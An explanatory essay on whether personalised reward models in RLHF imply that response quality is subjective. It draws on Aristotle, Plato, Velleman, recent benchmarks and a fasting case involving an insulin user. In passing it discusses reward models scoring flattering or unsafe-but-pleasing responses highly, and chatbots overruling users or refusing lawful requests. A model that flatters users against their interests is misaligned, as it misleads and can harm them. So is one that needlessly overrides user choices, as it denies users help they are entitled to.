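# Does tailoring AI responses to each user imply that their quality is subjective?

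## How a reward is fitted to one user, and the inference in dispute

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes a response to a prompt, the text a user types. Many fluent responses to a prompt are possible, and developers usually train the model to write better ones through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, a second model called the reward model learns from those comparisons to score responses, and developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

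Some newer reward models score the same response to a prompt differently for different users. Some people take this as a concession that the quality of a response is only a matter of what each user likes. Others hold that there are facts about what is good for a particular person, and that the person can be wrong about them. The two sides disagree about what the scores represent, which is easier to judge once it is clear where the scores come from.

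### From choices to scores

Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that tone, politeness and creativity rarely have a single correct version for a model to copy. In their example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chatbots, a user asked who the South African president is. One response was "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The user chose the second. The comparison includes the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not the reason for the choice, which could have been the accuracy, the advice to check or the fuller answer.

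A reward model turns a prompt *x* and a response *y* into one number, r(x, y). To connect these numbers with choices, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(a person chooses y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the first response scores 3 and the second scores 2, the difference is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the first response has a probability of about 1/1.37, or 73%, of being chosen. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

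Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from known choices. The developers adjust the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A choice with a predicted probability of 73% has a penalty of 0.31, and one with a predicted probability of 27% has a penalty of 1.31, so the least expected choices affect the scores most.

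Only differences between scores enter the formula, so scores of 103 and 102 would give the same 73% as 3 and 2, and no number of comparisons could tell the two pairs apart. *PerSPL* (2026) points out that in a personalised model, one can add a different constant to the scores for each user and prompt without changing the fit. If a response scores 5 for one user and 2 for another, that does not show that it served the first user better. The comparisons support a ranking only among responses to one prompt for one person.

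### One score for everybody, or one each

Using a single function r(x, y) means assuming that everyone's choices come from the same underlying scores. But people disagree, and there are two quite different ways to model this disagreement.

One method keeps the shared score and gives each person a reliability number, β, which multiplies the difference between two responses' scores before it goes into the formula. When the scores differ by 1, a person with a β of 2 picks the higher-scoring response 88% of the time, and a person with a β of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. Disagreement counts as error in this method, because there is only one ranking and some people follow it more reliably than others.

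The other gives each user *u* a separate score, r_u(x, y). Two people with opposite rankings can then both be perfectly reliable, each about their own. Training a whole reward model per person would take far more data than anyone supplies, so researchers share most of the machinery. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, build on a common scheme in which

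r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a short list of basic scores that all users share, such as conciseness or formality, and w_u is the list of weights that user *u* puts on them. In an invented example with two basic scores, a formal response gets 2 for formality and 0 for casualness, and a casual response gets the reverse. User A puts weight 0.75 on formality and 0.25 on casualness, so the formal response is worth 1.5 and the casual one 0.5. The difference is 1, which means A picks the formal response 73% of the time. User B has the opposite weights and picks the formal response 27% of the time.

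If one shared score is fitted to equal numbers of choices from A and B, the best-fitting difference between the two responses is zero, because half the choices favour each. The shared model therefore rates the responses as equally good, although each user prefers one of them, and a language model trained on it is not pushed towards either style. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt at a personalised reward model, describes the same result for users who split between detailed and concise answers. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the averaged reward failed at the task by every group's standard.

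When the groups are unequal in size, the shared score favours the larger group's choice, sometimes even when the other response has the higher average score. Suppose 60 users in 100 favour response A by 2 points and the other 40 favour response B by 8. About 53% of their pooled choices go to A, although B's average score across all users is 2 points higher. The same 53% would result if every user favoured A by 0.11 of a point. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a general proof that even the ranking by average score cannot be learned without a record of who made which choice.

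There are good reasons to want r_u, but it is less certain that current data contain enough to estimate it. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights into a part common to the population and a personal deviation, then measured what the deviations added. On Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, deleting every personal deviation changed accuracy on new choices by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On PRISM, a user's own fitted score predicted that user's choices no better than a stranger's did. The method did detect differences between users when they were planted in artificial data, where a user's own score beat a stranger's by 40 percentage points. Lee and colleagues, however, report that their personalised model beat a shared one on three benchmarks, including PRISM. The two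 teams used different base models and training methods, and Eldagla and colleagues allow that they could have missed individual preferences that are weaker or encoded in another way. Fitted scores therefore give only weak support to the claim that the better response varies from user to user, and medicine gives stronger support.

### The fasting case

Two people type the same question, "Should I start fasting to lose weight?" One is a healthy adult, and the other has type 2 diabetes and takes insulin. Of the two candidate responses, the encouraging one says that fasting is simple and free, and suggests eating only between noon and eight in the evening, starting tomorrow. The cautious one says to speak to a doctor before changing anything, because some medicines make fasting risky.

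The encouraging response is reasonable advice for the healthy user. In *What Can You Tell Your Patients About Intermittent Fasting*, an interview published by the US government's diabetes institute (NIDDK), the nutrition researcher Krista Varady reports that people who restricted their eating hours lost about 5% of their weight over 12 months, the same as people who counted calories.

Fasting is riskier for the user who takes insulin. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and an injected dose keeps working even if the user doesn't eat. If the user skips a meal without reducing the dose, their blood sugar can fall dangerously low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause confusion, seizures or loss of consciousness. The clinical review *From Fasting to Caloric Restriction* treats fasting as feasible for people with type 2 diabetes on insulin if they adjust their medication and monitor their glucose, but warns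 them against trying it on their own.

Varady feared that fasting would cause hypoglycaemia in her own trial but did not find it, and the few other trials found no higher risk than in their control groups. She still insists that patients on insulin work closely with their doctors to adjust the dose. *Effects of intermittent fasting on HbA1c and weight*, a meta-analysis, suggests that dose changes and closer monitoring may explain why insulin-treated patients reported fewer adverse events than patients on tablets. The danger for the insulin user is in starting to fast tomorrow without a doctor's help, as the encouraging response proposes.

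The case also stipulates that, given both responses, the insulin user picks the encouraging one, likes it more and would rate it higher. A personalised reward model that fits this user's choices well will score the encouraging response above the cautious one.

Such cases are common in real use. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected chat histories donated for research by 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had a language model rate the safety of the health advice twice, first without any information about the user and then with a profile drawn from that user's earlier conversations. About one in four of the conversations rated low-risk the first time were rated high-risk the second time. In one, ChatGPT had recommended heavy compound exercises for muscle tone. The advice scored 6 out of 7 for safety without the profile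 but 1 with it, because the profile showed a history of surgery on the small intestine, which made a hernia a serious risk.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), the source of the ChatGPT study's rating scale, describes a case even closer to the fasting one. A chatbot gave sensible weight-loss advice: eat a little less than you burn, walk more, and weigh yourself once or twice a week. The advice was rated 5 out of 7 for a generic user. The rating fell to between 2 and 3 for an invented 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia, because calorie targets and regular weighing can trigger a relapse.

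These ratings come from language models rather than clinicians, and they measure risk, not harm that anyone suffered. In both studies, the instructions also let the judge take a point off the overall score for a highly vulnerable user, which accounts for part of the drop. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore looked separately at the components of the score, whose scales were the same on both passes. When the judge saw the profile, it rated harm as more likely, more severe and less well guarded against in all four countries. Likelihood changed the most. It depends far more on who is reading than severity does, since severity can largely be judged from the advice itself.

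### The inference

The argument that tailoring responses implies that their quality is subjective has three lines. In the second line, an attitude is a state of favouring or disfavouring something, such as wanting, liking or preferring it.

1. Which of two responses is better varies with the user.
2. What varies with the person depends on that person's attitudes.
3. So the quality of a response is a matter of preference.

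The field's vocabulary makes the slide from the first line to the third easy to miss. Liu and colleagues introduce the hidden score as a measure of a response's quality, elsewhere call it a latent utility, and estimate it from preferences. If quality, utility and preference are all names for one number, then a number that differs between users looks like quality that differs with preference. Yet the same survey lists expertise and attention, alongside values, among the ways the people making the comparisons differ, and expertise is not an attitude. The *u* in r_u(x, y) shows only that the score depends on the user, not whether it depends on the user's tastes or on a fact such as a prescription for insulin.

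Hardly anyone will deny the first step after the fasting case, so the argument depends mainly on the second. That step is doubtful because people differ in their bodies, knowledge and circumstances as well as in what they favour. Whether the conclusion is right matters in practice, because a developer who accepts it has no reason, as far as the user's own good goes, to mark down a response that the user likes, while a developer who rejects it sometimes does.

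There are three competing views of what makes a response better for a user. On the actual-preference view, the better response is the one the user prefers. On the informed-preference view, it is the one the user would want for themselves if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. On the needs-and-circumstances view, it is the one that better serves the user's interests, given their needs, expertise, aims and situation, whether or not they prefer it or ever would.

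Which response is better in the insulin case depends on which of these views one takes. On the actual-preference view, the encouraging response is better for the insulin user because they prefer it. On the informed-preference view, the cautious response is better, provided that the user would want the warning once they understood what an unadjusted dose can do. If they understood this and still wanted only encouragement, the encouraging response would be better. On the needs-and-circumstances view, the cautious response is better either way, because the risk from the insulin is the same whatever the user wants to hear.

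## Being good for someone versus being good only from someone's point of view

The second line of the inference is the general claim that whatever varies with the person depends on that person's attitudes. One counterexample is enough to refute it, and two of the best come from ancient Greece.

### One rule, different verdicts

In Book II of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, a trainer has to decide how much food an athlete should eat. Suppose that ten pounds is too much and two pounds too little. The midpoint, six pounds, is the same for everyone. But the trainer won't order six pounds for every athlete, because that may be too little for Milo, a champion wrestler, and too much for a beginner.

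The trainer wants an amount that is neither too much nor too little for the person eating it, which Aristotle calls the mean "relatively to us". The same standard applies to both athletes, but the amounts differ because their bodies and training differ. Aristotle gives no formula for finding the amount, but he does not leave it to the athlete's taste. He goes on to define virtue as a mean of this kind, determined by reason as a prudent person would determine it.

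A drug dose allows a formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug works best at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and that a dose is worse the further it is from that. If patient *u* weighs m_u kilograms, a dose of *y* milligrams gets the score

r_u(y) = −|y / m_u − 10|

The best possible score is 0. For a patient who weighs 40 kilograms, a dose of 400 milligrams is 10 milligrams per kilogram and scores 0, while 800 milligrams is 20 per kilogram and scores −10. For a patient who weighs 80 kilograms, 400 milligrams scores −5 and 800 scores 0. The lighter patient is better off with 400 milligrams and the heavier one with 800.

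Like a personalised reward, this score has a subscript for the person and gives opposite rankings for two people, but it does not depend on what either person wants or believes. If the 40-kilogram patient wants the 800 milligrams, thinking that more medicine must be better, the score for that dose stays at −10. If that patient is a child who grows to weigh 80 kilograms, the score rises to 0, whatever the child wants.

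Some things that can be helped or harmed, such as plants, have no attitudes. In Plato's *Protagoras* (W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation), Socrates asks the celebrated professional teacher Protagoras whether good things are those that benefit people. Protagoras answers that some things benefit only horses, cattle or dogs, and others only trees. He says dung is good for a plant's roots but ruins its young shoots. Oil is bad for plants and for the hair of other animals, but good for human hair and skin. It is bad for the inside of the body, so doctors allow the sick very little of it in their food.

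Roots and shoots neither like nor dislike dung, so their attitudes cannot explain the difference. A critic could reply that "good for roots" means only that dung makes roots grow, whereas being good for a person involves more than that. The reply is fair, so the examples of the ration and the dose, which concern people, are more useful.

A person's circumstances can also include their attitudes. The doctors in Protagoras's speech allow the sick a little oil because it covers the smell of food, which disgusts them. A patient who did not mind the smell would presumably get none. The right amount of oil therefore depends partly on what the patient dislikes, although the doctors' aim is to get the patient fed without doing harm. Aristotle goes further and advises people to notice which pleasures attract them most and lean the other way, as one straightens a bent stick by bending it back. His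 advice depends on what each person likes, even though it steers them away from it.

A chatbot might give an impatient reader a short answer because the reader would give up on a long one. The reader's impatience is a fact about them that affects which answer is better, and any sensible adviser would consider it. Subjectivism is the stronger claim that somebody's favouring a thing is what makes it good.

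### Who benefits and who judges

The phrase "good for" is ambiguous, which makes the inference from tailoring to subjectivity look stronger than it is. In "six pounds of food is too little for Milo", Milo is the person eating, and the claim is equally true whether the trainer or the beginner says it. But people also use "for me" to mean "in my opinion", as in "for me, the second film was better", where the person named is the one judging.

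Fritzson (2016), in *Good, Good For, and Good Relative To*, argues that being good for a person is different from being good relative to a person. The first is a relation between a thing and the person whose good is in question, while the second means being good from that person's point of view. "Good according to" a person is weaker still, since it means only that the person thinks the thing is good.

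Suppose a mother asks a chatbot to explain fractions to her nine-year-old son, and the explanation drills him on the rules. The explanation is good for the son if it benefits him, and good according to his mother if she thinks well of it. Calling it good for the son relative to his mother means that it benefits him from her point of view. If his father disagrees about what a child needs from mathematics, the same explanation may not be good for the son relative to his father. A relativist holds that there is no further fact about which parent is right. Anyone else will say that the parents disagree about their son and that at least one of them is mistaken.

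Fritzson is a subjectivist who proposes that a person's attitudes for and against things fix that person's point of view, so the distinction is not just a tool for objectivists to win the argument. He also holds that calling something good relative to someone does not commit one to subjectivism, and that an objectivist can be a relativist. For instance, a child's safety might be good from a parent's point of view because of their kinship, even if the parent did not care about it. Someone who proved that quality is relative to each user's point of view would still need a further argument to show that it depends on the user's preferences.

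Some people reject this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* describes a simple "point of view theory", on which being good for Jack just is being good from a certain point of view. Milo's ration is a difficulty for this theory, because six pounds is too little for him even on a day when he has no appetite and thinks it plenty. A defender can answer that the relevant point of view is one that considers only Milo's interests, whatever he thinks. But then the defender has to explain what Milo's interests are, and Milo is again the person who benefits, while anyone who can work out his interests can judge what is good for him.

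In a personalised reward model, the roles of judge and recipient are easy to confuse because the user has both. The user makes the choices that train r_u and is also helped or harmed by the responses. The health-advice study by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella separated these roles. It kept the judge the same, so the ratings changed because of what the profile added about the person receiving the advice.

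### What a relativist has to claim

The trainer and the doctor each apply one standard to people in different circumstances, which is relativity of application. Relativism about value, by contrast, is the view that no standard is correct for everyone. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, David Velleman defends moral relativism and specifies what it requires.

Velleman compares "wrong" with "tall". A man may be tall for an Mbuti, from the Congo rainforest, but not for a Kikuyu, from Kenya, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is simply tall. A moral relativist thinks the same of wrongness. In Velleman's example, the Kikuyu say that female circumcision is not wrong and the Mbuti say that it is. Both may be speaking the truth, because each group means wrong for its own members. They still disagree in practice about how to treat young women, but there is no single statement that one group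 affirms and the other denies.

Velleman then distinguishes his relativism from an easier view that could be mistaken for it, that one universal rule, such as "take the means to your ends", leads to different conclusions in different circumstances. Suppose that an Mbuti who needs shelter has reason to build a lean-to, and a Kikuyu who needs shelter has reason to build a hut. If being Kikuyu is just one of the facts of the case, this is not relativism, because an Mbuti thinking about a homeless Kikuyu would also conclude that the Kikuyu should build a hut. He says a relativist must make the much stronger claim that the same complete set of facts is, for the Mbuti, a reason to build a lean-to and, for the Kikuyu, a reason to build a hut.

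Relativism is true of response quality if two judges could know everything about the user, reach opposite verdicts and both be right. A drug dose fails this test. A doctor in Nairobi and a doctor in Kinshasa who both know the drug and the patient's weight should prescribe the same amount, and if they don't, one of them has made a mistake. For responses, the description of the case must include everything about the user, such as their medicines, what they already know, what they are trying to do and what they enjoy. If only one verdict is then correct, whoever is judging, user-relative quality is only relativity of application. Different scores for different users are not evidence of relativism, because the users differ in facts that belong in the description.

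Even relativism would not imply that quality is a matter of each user's preference. Velleman compares reasons to directions, which are correct only relative to a starting point. "Straight ahead" is the correct way to Washington Square for someone walking south down Fifth Avenue, but that person can still get the directions wrong. In his theory of reasons, the starting point is a community's shared way of life, not one person's likes. To justify admiring unusual people, someone has to connect that admiration with attitudes that those around them ordinarily share. They can simply say that they feel differently, but then they have given up on justifying it.

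### Agreement is not objectivity

Whether something varies between people and whether it depends on attitudes are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Varies between people | Same for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not depend on attitudes** | The right dose of a drug is 400 mg for one patient and 800 mg for another, because of their weight. | Murder is wrong whoever commits it and whatever anyone feels about it. |
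| **Depends on attitudes** | Vanilla ice cream is better for one person and chocolate for another, because of what each enjoys. | Pain is bad for everyone, because everyone is averse to it. |

Philosophers disagree about which claims belong in which cell. A subjectivist, for instance, would move the murder example down a row. But each cell describes a consistent position, which is enough to show that the answer to one question cannot be inferred from the answer to the other.

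In the same chapter as the trainer example, Aristotle warns that not everything has a right amount that depends on the person and the occasion, and he lists murder, theft and adultery as always wrong. He can therefore hold that the right amount of food varies between athletes while murder is wrong for everyone, without treating either as a matter of opinion.

In the pain example, value is subjective but does not vary from person to person. This possibility is easy to overlook because people tend to associate subjectivism with disagreement. Velleman lists attitudes that human beings cannot help sharing, among them an aversion to pain, separation and frustration, and an inclination towards pleasure and company. If attitudes make things good or bad, these shared attitudes make the same things good or bad for all of us. The dependence on attitudes would show only in a creature that did not mind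 pain at all, since on this view pain would not be bad for it.

Velleman calls a norm "ubiquitous but not universal" if it holds within each community's perspective but not independently of them all. He credits the underlying point to the philosopher Sharon Street. His example is the taboo on incest. People call it a human universal, but they do not usually mean that a community without it would be breaking a rule that holds independently of every community's perspective.

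Agreement between users would therefore be no better evidence of whether quality is subjective than disagreement is. If every user preferred the more accurate of two answers, every r_u would rank the pair the same way. The accurate answer would be better for each user because they preferred it, on the actual-preference view, or because accuracy served their interests, on the needs-and-circumstances view. The scores would be identical on both views. Going back from personalised reward models to one shared score would not make quality any more objective.

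### The doctor, the cook and the future

If circumstances help to settle what is good for a person, someone else may know those circumstances better than that person does. Plato argues for something close to this in the *Theaetetus* (177c–179b, translated by Harold North Fowler in 1921). He is again arguing against Protagoras, this time against the doctrine that "man is the measure of all things", meaning that whatever seems so to a person is so for that person. Protagoras is dead by the time of the conversation, so Socrates puts the argument to Protagoras's friend Theodorus, a mathematician.

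Socrates starts with laws. He says some people will claim that whatever a city considers just is just for that city, but nobody dares to say the same about what is advantageous. A city makes laws to benefit from them, and it often fails. Socrates adds that benefit concerns the future, because a law has to prove useful after the city has passed it.

He then asks whether each person is also the measure of their own future. An ordinary man thinks he is about to come down with a fever, and a doctor thinks he is not. A follower of Protagoras could say that both are right because the man will be feverish for himself but not for the doctor. Theodorus calls this ridiculous. Socrates adds that a winegrower can judge better than a musician how sweet a wine will be, and that a cook can predict better than a guest how much the guest will enjoy a dinner. Even Protagoras charged high fees because he knew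 better than his pupils which arguments would persuade a court. Socrates concludes that some people are wiser than others, and that the wise person is the measure.

The doctor's forecast is about a fever, so we need the earlier point about the future to apply the example to benefit. A treatment benefits a patient if it leaves them better off later. The doctor can often predict its effects better than the patient can, and so can know better what will benefit the patient. The same is true of the insulin user and their doctor.

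Keeling (2020), in *Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions*, reports that scholars think highly of this argument. One calls it Plato's best against Protagoras, and many find fault with the more famous argument that Protagoras's doctrine refutes itself. But Keeling takes the argument to target a fairly narrow claim, that people are always right about their own future perceptions, such as whether they will feel hot or whether a wine will taste sweet to them. The argument is that this claim conflicts with Protagoras's own belief in experts. An expert who improves how things seem to other people has to predict what they will experience, so a doctor and a patient are predicting the same thing, and one of them can be wrong. A reader could escape the argument by denying that there are any experts, but would then have to deny that doctors know more than their patients about fevers.

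The cook's forecast is less helpful to an objectivist than the doctor's, because the cook is predicting the guest's own pleasure, though more accurately than the guest does. Socrates expressly declines to dispute what the guest finds pleasant while eating, but the guest can still be wrong about it beforehand. People can therefore make mistakes about what will be good for them even if their own response is what makes it good. For example, a chatbot user might pick the longer of two stories, expecting to enjoy it more, and be bored by the second page, which a subjectivist can readily call a mistake.

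Keeling finds a similar gap in the defence that Socrates offers on Protagoras's behalf earlier in the dialogue. The defence defines an expert as someone who can replace a patient's bad condition with a better one, but leaves open whether "better" means better by an objective standard or better in the patient's eyes.

Subjectivists can accept the examples of the trainer, the dose and the doctor for the same reason. They can say that patients want to get well, that this desire makes the right dose good for them, and that weight determines only how many milligrams they need. But subjectivists cannot use the variation between patients as evidence, because the difference in weight explains it whether or not their view is right.

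Suppose Aristotle's beginner is at the gymnasium only because his father sent him, and he cares nothing for wrestling, strength or his own health. The difference between his body and Milo's still explains why the trainer gives him less food. But a subjectivist who looks only to the beginner's own attitudes can deny that the ration is good for him, while an objectivist can say that it is. The examples don't show which of them is right, or answer the subjectivists' argument that only a person's own attitudes can explain why something is good for that person rather than for someone else.

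## The view that quality for a user is what the user prefers

The actual-preference view does not depend on inferring that quality is subjective from the fact that it varies between users. Someone can agree that the right dose of a drug differs between patients without being a matter of opinion, and still hold that the better of two chatbot responses for a given user is the one that user prefers.

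### The case for the user's preference

The most direct argument starts from the training data. Lee and colleagues infer each user's preferences from that user's choices alone. If the insulin user from the fasting case picks the encouraging response and ends up in hospital, the recorded choices don't change. A defender of the view can therefore say that the score doesn't measure benefit, because no information about benefit went into it. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds the best response for a user in a fixed pool after a few comparisons. The paper treats the user's answers as consistent and free of noise, and under that assumption a user never picks the worse of two responses.

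But Pădurean and colleagues make the assumption because it lets them find a response quickly, and it is not a theory of what makes responses good. The argument from training has a similar limit. A school could train a model on which lunches its pupils pick. The model's scores would represent only the pupils' picks, but it would not follow that a lunch is good just because pupils pick it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that such scores represent even a person's overall preferences, because the people who supply comparisons usually answer a narrow question, such as how well a response follows the instructions, rather than judging "goodness for the user as a whole".

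A defender can reply that lunches are a special case, because nutritionists have a measure of what a good one contains. Doctors can likewise measure the insulin user's blood sugar. But there is no agreed measure of how much a wedding toast or a summary of a novel benefits the person who asked for it, and most requests are more like these.

People other than the user find it hard to agree on whether a personalised answer is better. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, extracted facts about real users from a public log of chatbot conversations, then had five language models answer other prompts with and without those facts. Three annotators compared the answers and rated the personalised one no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. Agreement among the annotators was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reward models trained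 on the annotators' ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Zhang and colleagues write that "Personalization preference is inherently subjective" and that quality "should ultimately be judged by the user being personalized for".

The annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, about prompts the strangers had not written, so their disagreement may show only how little they knew. Two doctors treating a patient neither had met might disagree as much. There are also two possible reasons to let the user judge. The user's verdict might be what makes a response better, or the user might be best placed to tell which response serves them. Salemi and Zamani (2025), in *LaMP-QA*, a benchmark for personalised question answering, call the person who asked a question the most reliable evaluator of the answers. Calling the user reliable suggests the second reason, because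 a reliable evaluator is one whose judgments are usually correct.

Still, the lack of a measure is a good practical reason for developers to defer to users. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared two ways for a language model to vote on policies for a person. As a delegate, it copied the person's expressed preferences, and as a trustee, it weighed their short-term and long-term interests. On well-understood issues, trustee votes that favoured the long term were closer to expert consensus. On issues without clear agreement, they leaned more towards the model's default stance. The study simulated votes rather than personal advice, but the same worry applies to advice. A developer who overrules a user about a wedding toast has no expert consensus to appeal to, and may only be substituting the model's taste for the user's. *Positive Alignment*, a 2026 paper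 on AI and human flourishing, leaves open whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing.

Another, simpler argument is that people are entitled to decide what they want from a tool. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, observes that some users want a concise definition of a technical concept and others want a long explanation with examples, and calls these "not disagreements about quality but legitimate differences" in what helps a given person. Gârbacea argues that personalisation respects users' autonomy to define their own values, whereas a shared model imposes the majority's.

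Even so, Gârbacea does not fully accept the actual-preference view, and says that factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm the user should stay the same for everyone, whatever they say they prefer. Under those rules, the insulin user would get the warning. Gârbacea's general reason for such limits is that some behaviour affects people other than the user, but a missing warning about insulin mainly harms the user. Justifying the warning for the user's own sake requires a standard other than what the user currently prefers.

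*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) rejects this view, arguing that preferences "bundle values with other signals indiscriminately". One user might pick the shorter answer because they value plain speech, and another because they are tired. The paper also warns that companies have learned to exploit people while claiming to serve their preferences.

### A benchmark of personal preference

Researchers often say they have measured preference when they have measured something else. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests whether reward models can identify which of two responses suits a particular user. Its questions come from LaMP-QA, which Salemi and Zamani built from StackExchange, a group of forums where people put a question in the title of a post and describe their situation underneath. A language model read each description and listed the points that the asker wanted an answer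 to cover. This list, the user's rubric, has about five points.

Salemi and Zamani considered using the answers that askers picked. They decided against it because an asker sees only a few of the possible answers, so the pick "may not reflect their true preference".

For each of 2,830 questions, Ma and colleagues had the model Gemini-3-Flash write two answers of up to 100 words, both informed by the asker's earlier posts. The prompt for the first answer presented the rubric's points as what the user expected to see, while the prompt for the second presented them as things the user did not expect and told the model to avoid them. Ma and colleagues label the first answer "chosen" and the second "rejected", although the asker saw neither.

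In one case, a doctoral student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The rubric covers communication with the supervisor, the choice between methods and the effect on productivity. The chosen answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a change of direction. The rejected answer suggests moving the research towards the student's newer interests but does not address whether to tell the supervisor.

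Five annotators divided up the answers and scored each from 1 to 5 on four questions. Answers they criticised went back for rewriting, up to twice. The table gives the range of average scores across the three subject areas (arts, lifestyle and society).

| | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
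| Fit with the user's rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the two answers are equally good in general and differ only in how well they fit the individual. Rubric fit is the main difference, at about 3.4 points. But the rejected answers also scored lower on every general question, and the gap was widest for helpfulness, at 0.4 to 0.7 points. Each annotator gave all four scores, so a poor rubric score may have led them to lower the others. Another possible explanation is that an answer is less helpful when it leaves out what someone needs to know. The student's rejected answer doesn't answer the question in the title, which would be a fault no matter who asked.

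The best reward model, again Gemini-3-Flash, ranked the chosen answer higher 75.94% of the time in its best subject area, where guessing would give 50%. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models struggle to predict personal preferences, but the models received no information about the user, so they could only judge which answer would suit people in general. Ma and colleagues themselves attribute the above-chance results to an overlap between individual rubrics and ordinary good sense. With the rubric, Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. Giving reward models the user's earlier posts made them less accurate, but when a second model first turned the posts into a guess at the rubric, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level.

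In this procedure, outsiders check answers against needs that the user wrote down. This doesn't support the idea that quality is what the user likes on reading a response, because nobody asked the users what they liked. It fits better with a version of the actual-preference view that counts the user's stated priorities. It fits equally well with the needs-and-circumstances view, as long as people know what they need and say so, as the student seems to.

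The two readings give different results when a user leaves something out. Suppose the insulin user had posted the fasting question and said only that they wanted something simple and free. The rubric would contain nothing about hypoglycaemia, and the encouraging response would fit it better. Salemi and Zamani acknowledge that askers may unknowingly omit relevant points, and their scoring does not penalise an answer for missing them. But a user who unknowingly omits a need still has it, which is hard to explain if the user's stated priorities are the whole standard.

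Some other evaluations mix the two ideas, while others keep them separate. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a language model that grades responses is given the user's preferred level of, for example, technical vocabulary, and a note on why that level suits them. It is told to check for the "right level for this specific user", but its instructions don't cover a user who prefers a level that does not suit them. *PrefDisco* (2025) scores correctness and fit with preferences separately and requires both, so a wrong answer in the user's favourite style still fails.

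### A right to choose and a right answer

Some developers support the argument from entitlement. Anthropic wants its model Claude to treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". The specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from written principles, contains nearly the same words and adds the reasons that users have to live with the consequences of their decisions, and that withholding help because they might not cope is disrespectful and usually mistaken.

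These are good reasons to let people choose, but "deciding what is good" can mean having the authority to settle a question or making the answer true. A jury has the authority to decide whether a defendant is guilty, yet juries sometimes convict innocent people. The *SIGMA* specification also tells the model to point out risks the user may not have considered, and then respect the user's choice. There would be little reason to point out these risks if the user's choice could not be a mistake.

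One can therefore reject paternalism without accepting subjectivism. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that chatbots act as fiduciaries, advisers who, like lawyers, have a duty to serve their clients' interests. A client's best interests can differ from what they ask for, but a fiduciary offers guidance and leaves the decision to the client. This is the paper's response to the worry that such a chatbot would refuse to recommend a vape to an adult who asked for one. In the fasting case, a chatbot could explain the danger of an unadjusted dose and still answer the user's questions about meal times. Its developers would be respecting the user's right to choose while believing the choice was bad.

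Subjectivism is also compatible with paternalism. Someone who considers only a friend's preferences might still hide the friend's cigarettes, overriding what the friend wants now because the friend will be glad of it next week.

A defender of this view might fall back on comparing a chatbot to a tool. A knife that cuts cake well is a good knife even if its owner ought not to eat the cake, and perhaps a chatbot is good in the same way if it does what its user wants. This is plausible when someone asks for a table in a different format. But someone who asks "Should I start fasting to lose weight?" presumably wants to know whether fasting would be good for them, so an answer that pleases them but gets this wrong doesn't give them what they wanted. The defender can accept this and say that the wish for sound advice is also a preference, but then the user has at least two preferences, and different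 responses satisfy them.

### Which preference counts

The view that the better response is the one the user prefers is incomplete unless it specifies which preference counts, because a user's preferences can conflict. Suppose a novelist tells a chatbot that they want blunt criticism of a draft, but then picks a flattering review over a blunt one. Later, after several publishers have turned the book down, they wish they had read the blunt review. The priority they stated, the choice they made and their later judgement are all actual preferences.

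Such conflicts may not be rare. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that experts' stated criteria and reasons may not fully capture the scores they then give. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that preferences adapt to what is available, and that people sometimes change them on purpose, for instance by practising an art to appreciate it. If developers serve only a person's current preferences, they risk training systems that shift those preferences. If they combine preferences from different times, they have to decide how to weight them.

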